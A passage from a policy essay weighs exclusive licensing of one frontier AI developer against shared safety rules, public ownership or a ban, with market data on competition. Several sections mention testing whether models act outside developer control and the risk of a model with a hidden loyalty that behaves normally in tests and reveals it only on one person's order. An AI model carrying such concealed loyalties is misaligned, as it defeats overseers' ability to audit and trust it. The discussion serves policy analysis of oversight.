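Aschenbrenner has a similar objection. He says the governance structures that AI companies designed for themselves collapsed the first time anyone tested them. He notes that private companies make parts for American nuclear weapons but aren't allowed to possess a finished one. By that standard, a company could help build a superintelligent system but couldn't own it, whereas a licensee might own it. Ackerman, who wants public ownership, also compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction.

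Forethought thinks a private company is less likely than a government project to turn into a world government, because the company's government starts with far more force and can watch it, threaten it or take it over. A defender of private licenses could use this point, but Forethought expects the government to step in anyway once a company becomes powerful enough, and would rather design a public project in advance than have officials seize a private one in a hurry.

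## The case for several developers under common rules, and the calls for public ownership or a ban

A government worried about racing could let several developers compete, instead of picking one, and hold them all to the same safety rules. This would amount to an ordinary license. If the law made both companies in the earlier example spend three more months on testing, neither would lose customers to the other, and customers could still choose between them.

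Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks competition can spread good safety practices as well as bad ones. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says that when recruits choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He reports that once a few have done so, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. A sole licensee would face less of this pressure, because its researchers would have no other domestic frontier developer to join.

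Amodei doesn't think the pressure is enough. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) quotes his warning that one company's defection could endanger the public even if all the others operated safely. He therefore wants the law to bind every frontier developer.

### Anthropic's framework of June 2026

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes rules for the US Congress to adopt. They would apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and only if the developer earns more than $500 million from AI or spends more than $1 billion on AI research and development. The compute threshold is ten times MAGIC's and a hundredth of the one in Forethought's draft treaty. A company that crossed Anthropic's threshold would take on duties, while the other two plans would generally forbid training beyond theirs.

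Developers would have to test whether their models could help someone make a biological weapon, find and exploit flaws in important software, act outside their developer's control, or automate AI research, which could make the other three dangers worse. Each developer would publish its results along with regular reports on its overall risks, and at least one qualified outside evaluator would publish a review of them. Developers would also have to protect their model weights from theft, including by their own employees.

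The evaluator couldn't stop a release, but the government could block or deter one that posed a significant risk of catastrophe. Fines would depend on a company's worldwide revenue and rise with each violation. Anthropic also wants safeguards against officials misusing this power and suggests policymakers could begin with a lighter version. Congress could override state safety laws only by passing a federal law at least as strong as the framework.

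### What the two companies asked for in November

Amodei's essay, published on November 30, 2026, goes further than the June framework, in which Anthropic asked for government power over deployment. According to Stanton, Amodei would also let the government block the training of a frontier model and its use inside the company, as long as officials followed a well-defined procedure. Developers would have to assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using one internally, and disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed outside organizations would run mandatory tests. Deutscher (2026), in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts*, adds that these auditors would stage mock cyberattacks to see whether they could steal the model's weights.

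Amodei also wants independent evaluators to work inside every frontier company with roughly the same access as an employee. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* compares this to how supervisors oversee banks.

His most unusual proposal is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much more capable model to improve future ones. Safety work would be exempt, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Suppose a company needs six months to build its next model, and a newly trained model would let it work twice as fast. Without the rule, the company would finish in three months. With a 90-day wait, it would do half the work in the first three months and the other half in six weeks, finishing in four and a half months. If the new model could do the whole job in a week, the company would still need about three months. The rule therefore limits extreme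 speedups much more than modest ones. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, objects that progress could still accelerate dramatically, as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports.

Finally, Amodei wants the law to control how fast the whole industry advances. ПРАЙМ's *Глава Anthropic предложил пять принципов законодательного регулирования ИИ* (2026) describes two ways to do this. The government could cap the computing power that companies use for AI research, or it could block models that reach certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety. Amodei prefers the second, because it gives companies a direct reason to make their models safer, while a cap would only slow them down. He would leave the specific thresholds to a qualified agency.

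Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, published their own proposal a few hours later. They want to limit how much smarter than people AI may become, and to relax the limits as safety methods and human abilities improve. A developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. OpenAI argues that shared standards would keep careful companies from falling behind careless ones, and says it doesn't want a race with only one winner.

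Altman and Brockman would base the thresholds largely on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, with lower scores being better. A model that gave every correct next token a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4. Companies could compare their scores only if they tested their models on the same text and no model had seen that text in training. Perplexity also can't be used to predict what a model will do when it works alone for hours, which is a good reason to combine it with other evaluations, as OpenAI proposes. At the first threshold, developers would mainly have to show that people can still monitor the model.

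The post doesn't say who would set these limits or punish a company that broke them. If the developers agreed among themselves to hold back their products, they might look like a cartel. Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

Capability limits could help competition, since rivals could catch up while the leader waited for permission to continue. It is uncertain whether Congress will pass any. Stanton reports that Democrats, who take control of both houses of Congress in January, are expected to push for AI rules. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, expects the Trump administration to veto them.

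### Would the rules shut out small developers?

David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". "These are fixed costs that big labs can absorb," he wrote in a post quoted by an Axios article that Ya Libnan republished. He also said the plan wouldn't work for the many small custom models that businesses are adopting.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why fixed costs worry him. Suppose assessments and audits cost $20 million a year for each model, however many customers it has.

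| | Annual revenue | Models | Compliance cost | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large developer | $20 billion | 2 | $40 million | 0.2% |
| Small developer | $100 million | 1 | $20 million | 20% |
| Maker of custom models | $100 million | 100 | $2 billion | 2,000% |

If each company would otherwise keep 10% of its revenue as profit, the large developer's profit falls from $2 billion to $1.96 billion. The small developer goes from a $10 million profit to a $10 million loss, and the maker of custom models has to close. The large developer might even come out ahead, because if having fewer small rivals let it raise prices by 1% without losing customers, it would gain $200 million, five times what it spends on compliance. A company can therefore have a selfish reason to ask for rules that cost it money.

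The obvious reply to Sacks's objection is to exempt small companies. Both smaller companies in the table fall below Anthropic's revenue threshold, so they would have no obligations unless they spent more than $1 billion on research. Diario TI says that Amodei's November proposal would also cover only frontier companies. Sacks's objection therefore mostly does not apply to these proposals, though it would be decisive against rules for every model.

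The exemption doesn't help companies that are trying to grow. A developer with $490 million in revenue and a model above the compute threshold would earn $49 million at the same 10% margin. If its revenue passed $500 million, it would owe $20 million and wouldn't earn $49 million again until its revenue reached $690 million. It might stay small or sell itself to a larger company.

A newcomer trying to match the leaders would probably spend more than $1 billion on research anyway, so $20 million is a minor expense and delay is the bigger problem. If officials take four months to test a new model, an established developer can keep selling its old one, but the newcomer has nothing to sell. The newcomer also has fewer lawyers and government contacts. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video startup Argil, argues that even when rules are aimed only at frontier companies, the incumbents get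 to write them and keep others out, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

Exemptions also leave some dangers unaddressed. The Axios article notes that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models, especially those that users can download and strip of their safeguards. As training methods improve, a developer might build a dangerous model with fewer than 10²⁵ operations. A lower threshold would cover more of these models but burden more small companies.

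Even a rule that treated all large developers alike could restrict open-weight models more than closed ones. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, so a cautious official has more reason to block its release than to block the release of a closed model with the same abilities. If officials often did so, developers of closed models would face less competition from free alternatives, whether or not anyone intended that.

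### Would the rules hold back the large ones?

Some critics worry instead that the rules would be too weak to restrain the large developers. Charlie Bullock, senior policy director at the research organization LawAI, agrees with much of Amodei's essay but thinks Anthropic's lobbying contradicts it. According to Common Dreams, he says the only federal bill the company has supported is an industry draft from October. The draft would override some state laws and let the government block a model only if it threatened imminent catastrophic harm. Ackerman reports that the draft set the threshold at 50 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage. He describes this as permission to harm up to 50 people, which is unfair, because a limit on when regulators may block a model doesn't make smaller harms legal. But the draft is much weaker than what Amodei asked for six weeks later.

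Amodei has since promised to make stronger legislation one of his top priorities. He also opposes any weakening of companies' existing liability for harm, and would let states go further than federal law in most areas. Bullock doubts that Anthropic will follow through and suggests, as a test, writing the bill Amodei describes and asking the company to endorse it.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz supports mandatory risk reports but fears that companies could game them. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he says Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy a California law and kept another that it treats as the real one. He also says that Anthropic and OpenAI have not given embedded evaluators the full access they promised, partly because they want to protect trade secrets. If well-meaning companies limit the access they offer voluntarily, others would probably fight such access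 in court.

The capture dispute is therefore about two different failures. Sacks fears rules that keep rivals out, while Bullock fears that the companies will write rules that barely constrain them. A bill could fail in both ways if it demanded expensive paperwork from every developer but almost never let officials block a model.

### Cotra's two remedies

Safe models could still give their developer too much power. Cotra fears that a small lead could grow quickly once AI does most AI research, so she considers keeping several companies at the same level. But she thinks a tighter race would leave less time for safety work, and that keeping the companies level would be hard. She is more interested in two rules that would limit what the leading company could do with its advantage.

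Her first rule would require companies that use a model internally to sell it to anyone who wants to buy it. Otherwise a leading company could keep its best model for itself and use it to develop weapons that threatened the US military. If the company had to sell the model, the government and rival developers could use it to defend themselves.

Cotra's rule would conflict with restricted release, because OpenAI would have to sell GPT-6 Cyber to everyone or stop using it internally. The conflict may get worse, since Axios reports that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their most powerful internal models are no longer safe to release. If regulators blocked the release of such a model, the rule would require the company to stop using it too. A company could also technically obey the rule by charging a billion dollars for access, so the rule would need some control over prices.

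Her second rule would make companies train their models to obey the law rather than the company. They would also need internal controls to stop the chief executive, or anyone else, from secretly training a model to do otherwise. For example, the AI that runs a police force's communications should refuse if an executive tells it to ignore the mayor's lawful orders. But laws are often vague and differ between countries, and a government that can change the law can change what the model will do.

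Cotra says both rules would need a third party to verify compliance. For the first, an inspector would have to compare the models running on the company's computers with those on sale. The second would be harder to check, because a model with a hidden loyalty might behave normally in thousands of tests and show it only when a particular person gave an order. An inspector would probably need to examine the training data and the records of who had changed the model, the kind of access companies have been reluctant to give.

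### Public ownership

Ackerman, a journalist, thinks AI is too dangerous to leave to the wealthy owners of a few companies. In October 2026 he pointed out that outsiders can't see inside these companies, so they can't tell whether developers are building something that could cause extinction or exaggerating its power to attract investors before going public. He suspects it may be both. He cites Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Ackerman finds it appalling that people who believe this keep working on AI.

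Public owners could stop a dangerous project without worrying about a share price. Officials could also inspect everything, though they might then classify what they found. The main difficulty is that the government would be regulating its own property. In a comment on Cotra's essay, a reader, Linch, worried that nationalization could give the executive branch control over what models learn to value and when they are released. And if the state bought every leading developer, a customer who disliked one company's terms could switch only to another with the same owner.

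### Prohibition

Others want nobody to build superintelligence. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Common Dreams reports that the bill would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced AI development until Congress passed comprehensive regulations.

Some prohibitionists are particularly angry with Anthropic. Just before its stock-market debut in November, a group of them released the "MisAnthropic Statement". Dossier, in an article hostile to both sides, reports that the statement accuses Anthropic of exploiting its reputation for safety and condemns its "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good". Signatories include Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence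 Research Institute (MIRI).

Supporters of a ban and supporters of common rules disagree about whether anyone can tell in advance that a model is safe. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that scientists don't know how to determine what dangers a model might pose later, so approving models one by one would give companies official permission to continue dangerously. Amodei believes that people can build AI safely and says Anthropic would stop if it concluded otherwise. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes this, or why he expects the company to notice if the belief were wrong. If Westover and Sheffield are right, mandatory tests would create false confidence, however independent the testers were.

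Amodei also considers a pause infeasible and fears that authoritarian states would build advanced AI first. To address this, MIRI proposes an agreement between the United States and China. Dossier says the agreement would move AI chips into declared facilities, monitor their use and restrict some research. The article calls this tyranny and prefers to spread power through open models. A ban wouldn't by itself create a monopoly, because companies could still compete to sell AI below the forbidden level. But it would need an authority strong enough to stop everyone, and some of its supporters would let that authority build what others may not. For example, Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, wants Britain to prohibit superintelligence and is one of the three people who proposed MAGIC.

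## What an exclusive license would require and what it would change

An exclusive license would go much further than anything the US government did in 2026, although officials once required a license for two named models.

### What the US government did in 2026

In the spring, the White House asked Anthropic not to give more customers access to Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* notes that officials had no specific authority to block a model and no set threshold for doing so. Anthropic could have refused, but its relations with the government were already poor. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime."

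President Trump was due to sign an executive order on AI on May 21 but canceled the ceremony. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, reports that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks had campaigned against it overnight. Trump signed a similar order on June 2. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models have strong enough cyber capabilities to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may voluntarily give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners.

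One clause of the order prevents its section on frontier models from being read as authority for mandatory licensing. The clause doesn't stop Congress from passing a licensing law or officials from using a different statute, as officials did ten days later. National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* calls the clause an explicit prohibition, which overstates its scope.

On June 12, the government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered people inside the United States and the company's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* explains that the Commerce Department relied on a 2018 export-control law and required Anthropic to get a license before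 sharing either model with a foreign national. According to Tech Policy Press, Anthropic couldn't reliably screen users by nationality, so it shut both models off for everyone.

National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog questions its legal basis, partly because the Commerce Department has said that merely potential access to controlled technology doesn't count as releasing it.

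The government was worried about a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method had turned up only minor, known software flaws, which other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find (Aydoğan Ağlarcı, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive*). The Commerce Department soon lifted the controls, and access began to return on July 1 (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). The government's letter had required a license, but it restricted one developer and left its rivals free to sell, whereas an exclusive license would let one developer sell and restrict its rivals.

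Releases to selected partners limit who may buy a model, not who may build one. On the day Trump signed the June order, Anthropic said about 150 more organizations would get early access to Mythos Preview, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Signs AI Executive Order Seeking Oversight of Frontier Models*. OpenAI had announced a competing tool, GPT-5.5-Cyber, the month before.

On September 29, executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's AI company signed the White House accord, which doesn't forbid anyone to build AI. According to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*, it is voluntary and asks each company to assess risks, check its own models' abilities and let outsiders review its work.

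Five days later, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal AI policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission is a member, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The force adopted its charter on October 15, which gave it 120 days, until February 12, 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the first meeting didn't discuss new laws or rules. The charter does propose examining whether developers should have a legal duty to report security breaches (Hindustan Times), though that duty would leave every developer in business.

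### What Congress would have to decide

An exclusive license would almost certainly need an act of Congress, because no existing statute clearly lets the president forbid Americans to train AI models at home. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin counts 56 Democratic senators and at least 250 Democratic representatives in the new Congress. Even if all of them supported a license, they would need four Republican senators to pass it, and 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives to override a veto. There is no bill to examine, so any account of the later steps has to be inferred from existing law and from the plans for a single project.

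Congress would first have to define the forbidden activity. Officials can check whether a planned training run complies with a compute limit before it begins, but the limit would become outdated as training methods improved. A capability limit is more closely tied to the danger, but nobody can be sure what a model can do until someone has trained it. A law would probably use both, forbidding training above a certain amount of compute and further work on any smaller model that tests show exceeds the capability limit. It would also have to cover improvements to existing models, or a rival could download one and build on it.

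Someone would then have to pick the licensee. Congress could name a company or tell an agency to choose the one with the best safety and security record. Either way, the companies not chosen would probably sue. An auction would bring the public some of the monopoly profit in advance, but the highest bidder might be the company that planned to charge the most.

Developers that didn't win the license would still have models on the market. Withdrawing those models at once would break the products that customers had built on them. If the developers could keep selling the models but not improve them, customers would have an alternative for a while. In the earlier pricing example, the leader could charge 35 because customers valued the alternative at 15 less than the leader's model. If the alternative fell behind by another 10 a year, the leader could charge 45 after one year, 55 after two and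 its full monopoly price of 60 after three.

Researchers at the companies that did not get the license could join the licensee, work on permitted AI or move abroad. Export rules might forbid them from sharing what they know with a foreign employer, but officials would struggle to enforce this. The companies' chips would be easier to deal with, because their owners could rent them to the licensee or use them to run permitted models.

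Compensation could be very expensive. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use. If Congress made the companies that lost out on the license hand over their weights or data centers, they would have a strong claim, since the Supreme Court held in 1984 that trade secrets can count as property. Their claim would be weaker if Congress only barred them from further training. In 1887, the Court decided that Kansas owed a brewer nothing after a ban on alcohol destroyed most of his brewery's value. But that ban applied to every brewer, while an exclusive license would send the excluded companies' customers to a competitor, and a court might treat that differently. Transformer reported in the spring that a new funding round would value Anthropic at more than $900 billion. Compensating one company of that size for a tenth of its value would cost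 more than $90 billion.

### Keeping everyone else out

Large training runs are fairly easy to find. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a run of 10²⁷ operations, the limit in Forethought's draft treaty, would occupy about 290,000 chips for 100 days. Officials could make chip sellers and cloud companies report any customer with that many. But if better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year, a rival could reach the same capability four years later with about 3,600 chips in 100 days. Officials would have to keep lowering the limit and have inspectors watch smaller and smaller data centers.

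Running a finished model takes much less hardware than training one, sometimes a single machine, so limits on training would not stop people from using the open-weight models they already have. Congress could forbid websites to host the weights and cloud companies to run them. Most hospitals, insurers and other businesses would obey, but anyone with a copy on a private disk, including a criminal, could ignore the law.

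Foreign developers would also keep publishing new models. Transformer reports that two House committees have already asked Airbnb and Anysphere, which makes the code editor Cursor, how they use Chinese models. To keep foreign models out, the government would have to block downloads and foreign online services, and companies would have to check whether any of their software relied on those models. Anthropic's customers faced a smaller task like this in June, when National Law Review suggested that they search their internal tools, sales platforms and code-management systems for connections to the two restricted models.

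The government's existing powers might not extend this far. The main US sanctions law exempts informational materials such as films and publications, and a court might count model weights among them. Developers could also argue that publishing weights is protected speech. If the government lost these cases or didn't want to police downloads, the license would create only a partial monopoly. Only one company could build the most capable models in the United States, but its customers could still use foreign or older ones.

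### What would change

Rivals' research would stop first, because a company that can't train its next model has no reason to keep the team designing it. The licensee could hire some of these researchers and run several teams of its own. Forethought thinks that teams within a single project might still race one another, but the same managers would decide which teams got enough chips.

Customers would lose their outside option more gradually, as the frozen models fell behind. When Fable 5 disappeared in June, its users could turn to Anthropic's older Opus 4.8 or to another company's latest model. If a sole licensee's best model disappeared, its customers could turn only to older or foreign models.

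Independent experts would have no comparable system to test. Anthropic defended Fable 5 by comparing it with GPT-5.5, and anyone with access to both could check whether the comparison was fair. With only one frontier developer, an expert who found a dangerous ability or a slanted answer would struggle to tell whether the company had made a mistake or whether any equally capable model would behave the same way.

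The most capable AI would have the same values and refuse the same requests for everyone, unless the licensee chose to offer several versions. A nursing student whose question is refused can now try another chatbot, but under an exclusive license the other chatbot would be outdated.

Foreign governments might respond before the licensee had trained anything. Forethought expects that centralizing American development would prompt China to speed up its own work and try harder to steal model weights. China might also try to slow the United States down, for example by blockading Taiwan, whose factories make most of the world's advanced chips. In that case the licensee might have no more time for safety work than the competing companies had. Politicians who had justified the license as a way to beat China would also find it harder to order a pause. In June the US government cut off every foreign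 user without warning, so America's allies would have good reason to fund their own developers or use Chinese open models.

### Terms that could replace competition

Congress could attach conditions to the license that do some of the work competition does now.

| Term | What it would replace | Who would enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Price cap | Rivals who undercut the leader | A commission like those that regulate utilities |
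| Duty to serve all customers | Other suppliers for people the licensee turns away | The same commission, and the courts |
| Equal access to internally used models | Pressure to sell the best system before a rival does | Inspectors with access to the licensee's computers |
| Outside audits | Rivals and independent experts who look for faults | Evaluators chosen and paid by the government |
| Limits on lobbying | Competitors who lobby for the opposite policy | Election and lobbying regulators |
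| Fixed term and re-bidding | The threat that a better company will take over the market | The agency that awards the license |

A cap on the price per token wouldn't cap the customer's bill. If a new version of the model uses twice as many tokens for the same task, the task costs twice as much. The commission would have to set prices per finished task, which would require it to judge the quality of the work, and that quality changes with every version. If the commission instead guaranteed the licensee a 10% return on its investment, each extra $1 billion spent on data centers would add $100 million to the permitted profit, even if nobody needed the data centers.

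A duty to serve would need exceptions for customers who might misuse the model. Being refused would matter more than it does now, because a security consultant who failed the developer's vetting would have no other frontier developer to try. He could appeal to the commission, but he might lose his clients while he waited.

Cotra's rule that companies must sell the models they use internally would provide equal access. Forethought suggests two other ways to limit a leading developer. The first would require the leader to offer cheap access to models close to its best. The second would require it to sell other developers the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective compute (compute adjusted for improvements in training methods). This would limit its lead in capability, however fast AI was improving. Under an exclusive license, the buyers could run and adapt these models but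 not train successors that crossed the legal limit.

Auditors could see training data and internal records that rivals never see. But they would have less reason than rivals to search hard for a hidden loyalty, because a rival that exposes one may win customers, while an auditor earns the same fee whether or not it finds one. Congress could reduce this problem by paying auditors a large reward for each serious fault they find.

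Forethought suggests restricting a single project's right to buy advertisements, invest in media companies or lobby politicians. Federal law already bars government contractors from contributing to federal candidates, but a broader ban would probably face a First Amendment challenge. It also wouldn't cover answers about politics from the licensee's model, so the auditors would have to check those too.

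A more basic problem with re-bidding is that the licensee might be the only credible bidder. If the license lasted ten years, no other American company would have trained a frontier model in that time. Congress could make a losing licensee hand its weights, data and safety records to the winner. But a licensee that expected to lose would then have little reason to invest during the license's final years, because a competitor would get the results.

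### One project to train, many companies to sell

Forethought also suggests a central project that would do only safety testing and pre-training, the first stage of building a model, in which it learns from an enormous amount of text and other data. Many private companies would then get access to models close to the project's best, adapt them and sell them. A private licensee could run the central project.

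Under this arrangement customers could choose between companies again, and a seller whose version refused too many medical questions would lose business to one whose version didn't. American developers also wouldn't race each other to the next pre-training run.

But competition between sellers would lower prices only if someone also capped the fee the project charges them. In the pricing example, each unit costs 20 to provide. If the project charged sellers a fee of 40 per unit, competition would push the price down to 60, the same price a monopolist would charge, and the project would collect all the profit.

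The boundary between pre-training and adaptation would also cause trouble. Developers make models much more capable after pre-training, for example by rewarding them for solving difficult problems. If sellers could do this with unlimited compute, they might race each other again and produce abilities that the project's safety tests never covered. If their compute were limited, the project would have to do more of the work itself, and the sellers' versions would differ less. A hidden loyalty planted during pre-training might also survive in every version, and then customers who compared sellers wouldn't notice a difference.

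### Would the terms last?

Forethought objects that rules like these would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival", and so easier to reverse. A licensee that overcharges loses money only if a regulator acts, and it can lobby the regulator, hire the regulator's staff or wait for the next election.

Events in 2026 support this objection. Opposition from a few prominent people helped stop the May order overnight, and the June restrictions were imposed in one afternoon and ended within three weeks. But the executive branch made both decisions. Terms that Congress wrote into the license would be harder to repeal, because a repeal would normally need 60 votes in the Senate. A president who disliked them could still appoint lenient regulators or cut the inspectors' budget. Congress could guard against this by letting customers sue the licensee.

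Competition depends on policy too. Antitrust law can stop the leader from buying its rivals, and the June letter took a leading model off a competitive market without a vote in Congress. But officials usually have to act to end competition among several healthy companies, whereas they can end a price cap by not enforcing it. Forethought's objection is right about most of the terms.

Forethought also asks what would stop a centralized project from ignoring its checks once it became hugely powerful. Fines and lawsuits work only on a company that obeys the courts. But once other companies have the weights of a recent model, neither the licensee nor a later government can easily take them back. Those copies would lose value as the licensee developed better models. They would also weaken the security case for having a single developer, since spies would again have several targets.

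## Does competition discipline the leading developers?

The case for competition assumes small leads and easy switching. Three years of market data make it possible to check both, at least roughly.

### How often the lead changes

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, combines more than 50 tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, the first of 17 models to take the lead between then and June 2026. Those 17 models led for a median of about seven weeks, and the longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days.

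The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* describes this as the lead changing hands 17 times, and concludes that competition has become much fiercer. But Epoch counts every record-setting model, including those that beat a model from the same company. A later edition of Epoch's table also has 17 record-setting models after GPT-4. Nine of them took the record from another company, and the other eight were OpenAI models that beat an earlier OpenAI model. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. From then until Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, OpenAI held the record for all but about 40 of 635 days.

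The margins were often tiny, so competition may have been stronger than this suggests. In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro led Fable 5 by 0.3 points on Epoch's index, and in the later edition Fable 5 leads by 0.8. Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored within 1.5 points of one another that summer, while the uncertainty range for each was about six points wide. The size of the gap matters more to customers than who is first. As in the earlier pricing example, even a permanent leader would have little power over prices if its rival were nearly as good.

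Epoch finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 came from the United States, and that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average. If the US government licensed a single American developer, the best remaining alternatives would start out about seven months behind.

### What happens to prices

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) tracked the cost of reaching a given test score from April 2024 to November 2025. Instead of comparing prices per token, it calculated the cost of a whole test by multiplying the tokens each model used by their price. The main analysis leaves out models that were no better than an earlier, cheaper one. The cost fell by a factor of about 5 a year on graduate-level science questions and about 12 on competition mathematics. The estimate for software engineering was also about 5, but it came from so few models that the data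 are also consistent with no decline.

Prices might have fallen only because the technology improved. To separate the causes, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models, which should sell for close to what they cost to run. They attribute the faster fall among closed models to shrinking profit margins. Their figures imply the following breakdown:

| Yearly factor by which the cost fell | Science questions | Competition mathematics |
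|---|---|---|
| Better models and software | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Cheaper hardware | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Narrower margins | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Total (the three multiplied) | 5.3 | 11.7 |

On these numbers, technology accounted for most of the change. The estimates are rough, though, and the true total for mathematics could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 26. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) relies heavily on the figure of 3.2 to estimate efficiency progress, but notes that other measures are much higher.

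The table probably understates what competition does, because a developer without rivals could keep much of the saving from better technology. In the pricing example, a company with no rival charged 60 when each unit cost 20 to provide. If its cost fell by 80%, to 4, its most profitable price would fall by only 13%, to 52. Closed models' actual prices fell at least as fast as those of open ones, which suggests that rivals forced developers to pass their savings on. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a monopolist would pass on more if its customers responded more strongly to price, and it might also discount last year's capability once it had something better to sell.

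Developers rarely cut the price of a model after releasing it. Gundlach and colleagues found only one case in their data of a closed developer changing a model's price. Customers benefit when they switch to a newer model or a rival's, so a hospital that kept using the same model for a year would have paid the same rate throughout.

Developers do seem to respond to rivals when they price new models. Fable 5 cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens when Anthropic launched it in June, twice the price of Claude Opus, according to Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. In November Anthropic priced Fable 5.2 at $8 and $40, and TecAdmin shows that OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra at the same prices eight days later. The match could mean that OpenAI couldn't charge more than Anthropic, or that neither company wanted to start a price war.

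### Why the newest models can still cost more

The best available performance is getting more expensive, even as the price of any fixed level of performance falls. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running the top-scoring model on their tests rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. If tokens become ten times cheaper but the new top model uses 50 times as many, a task costs five times as much. Customers can't always avoid the extra tokens. TecAdmin notes, for example, that they can't turn off Fable 5.2's reasoning, which uses tokens they pay for. On the science questions, about half of the measured progress coincided with higher spending. Models held to a fixed budget stopped improving on that test, though they kept improving at mathematics and programming.

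Competition can push prices down toward the cost of computing, but it can't eliminate that cost. Gundlach and colleagues warn that the best models, which many ordinary consumers can use today, could become affordable only to organizations with large budgets. That could happen even in a perfectly competitive market.

### Do customers switch?

Some investors who publish surveys of market share own stakes in the companies they rank, so data on actual use are more reliable. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, studied OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives software developers access to many companies' models. New models gained users quickly, and their use stabilized within weeks. Some took most of their users from competing models, while others mainly attracted new demand. Many apps used several models at once. Fradkin concludes that the models differ enough for AI companies to keep some customers,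 and some power over prices, even as better models arrive. OpenRouter's customers probably switch models more easily than most, since easy switching is much of what the marketplace offers.

Revenue figures show that OpenAI's early start didn't keep competitors out. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* (Kahn, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report, based on unnamed sources, that Anthropic's revenue had reached an annual rate of $65 billion by August, more than seven times its rate at the end of 2025. This growth doesn't prove that customers left OpenAI, because Anthropic could have grown this quickly by winning new customers or selling more to existing ones.

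Staying with one developer also takes work. TecAdmin warns that Fable 5.2 rejects some settings that older Claude models accepted, so programmers who upgrade may have to change their code. Developers retire old models, and Anthropic promises to keep Fable 5.2 available only until November 2027. A company that has to rewrite and retest its software anyway can compare rival models at the same time, so leaving takes less extra work than it would if the old model were never retired.

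### The cloud companies beneath the developers

A customer who changes developers may still pay the same cloud company. Anthropic sells Fable 5.2 directly and through the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds. If a bank that uses Claude through Google Cloud replaces it with Gemini, Google keeps the bank as a customer.

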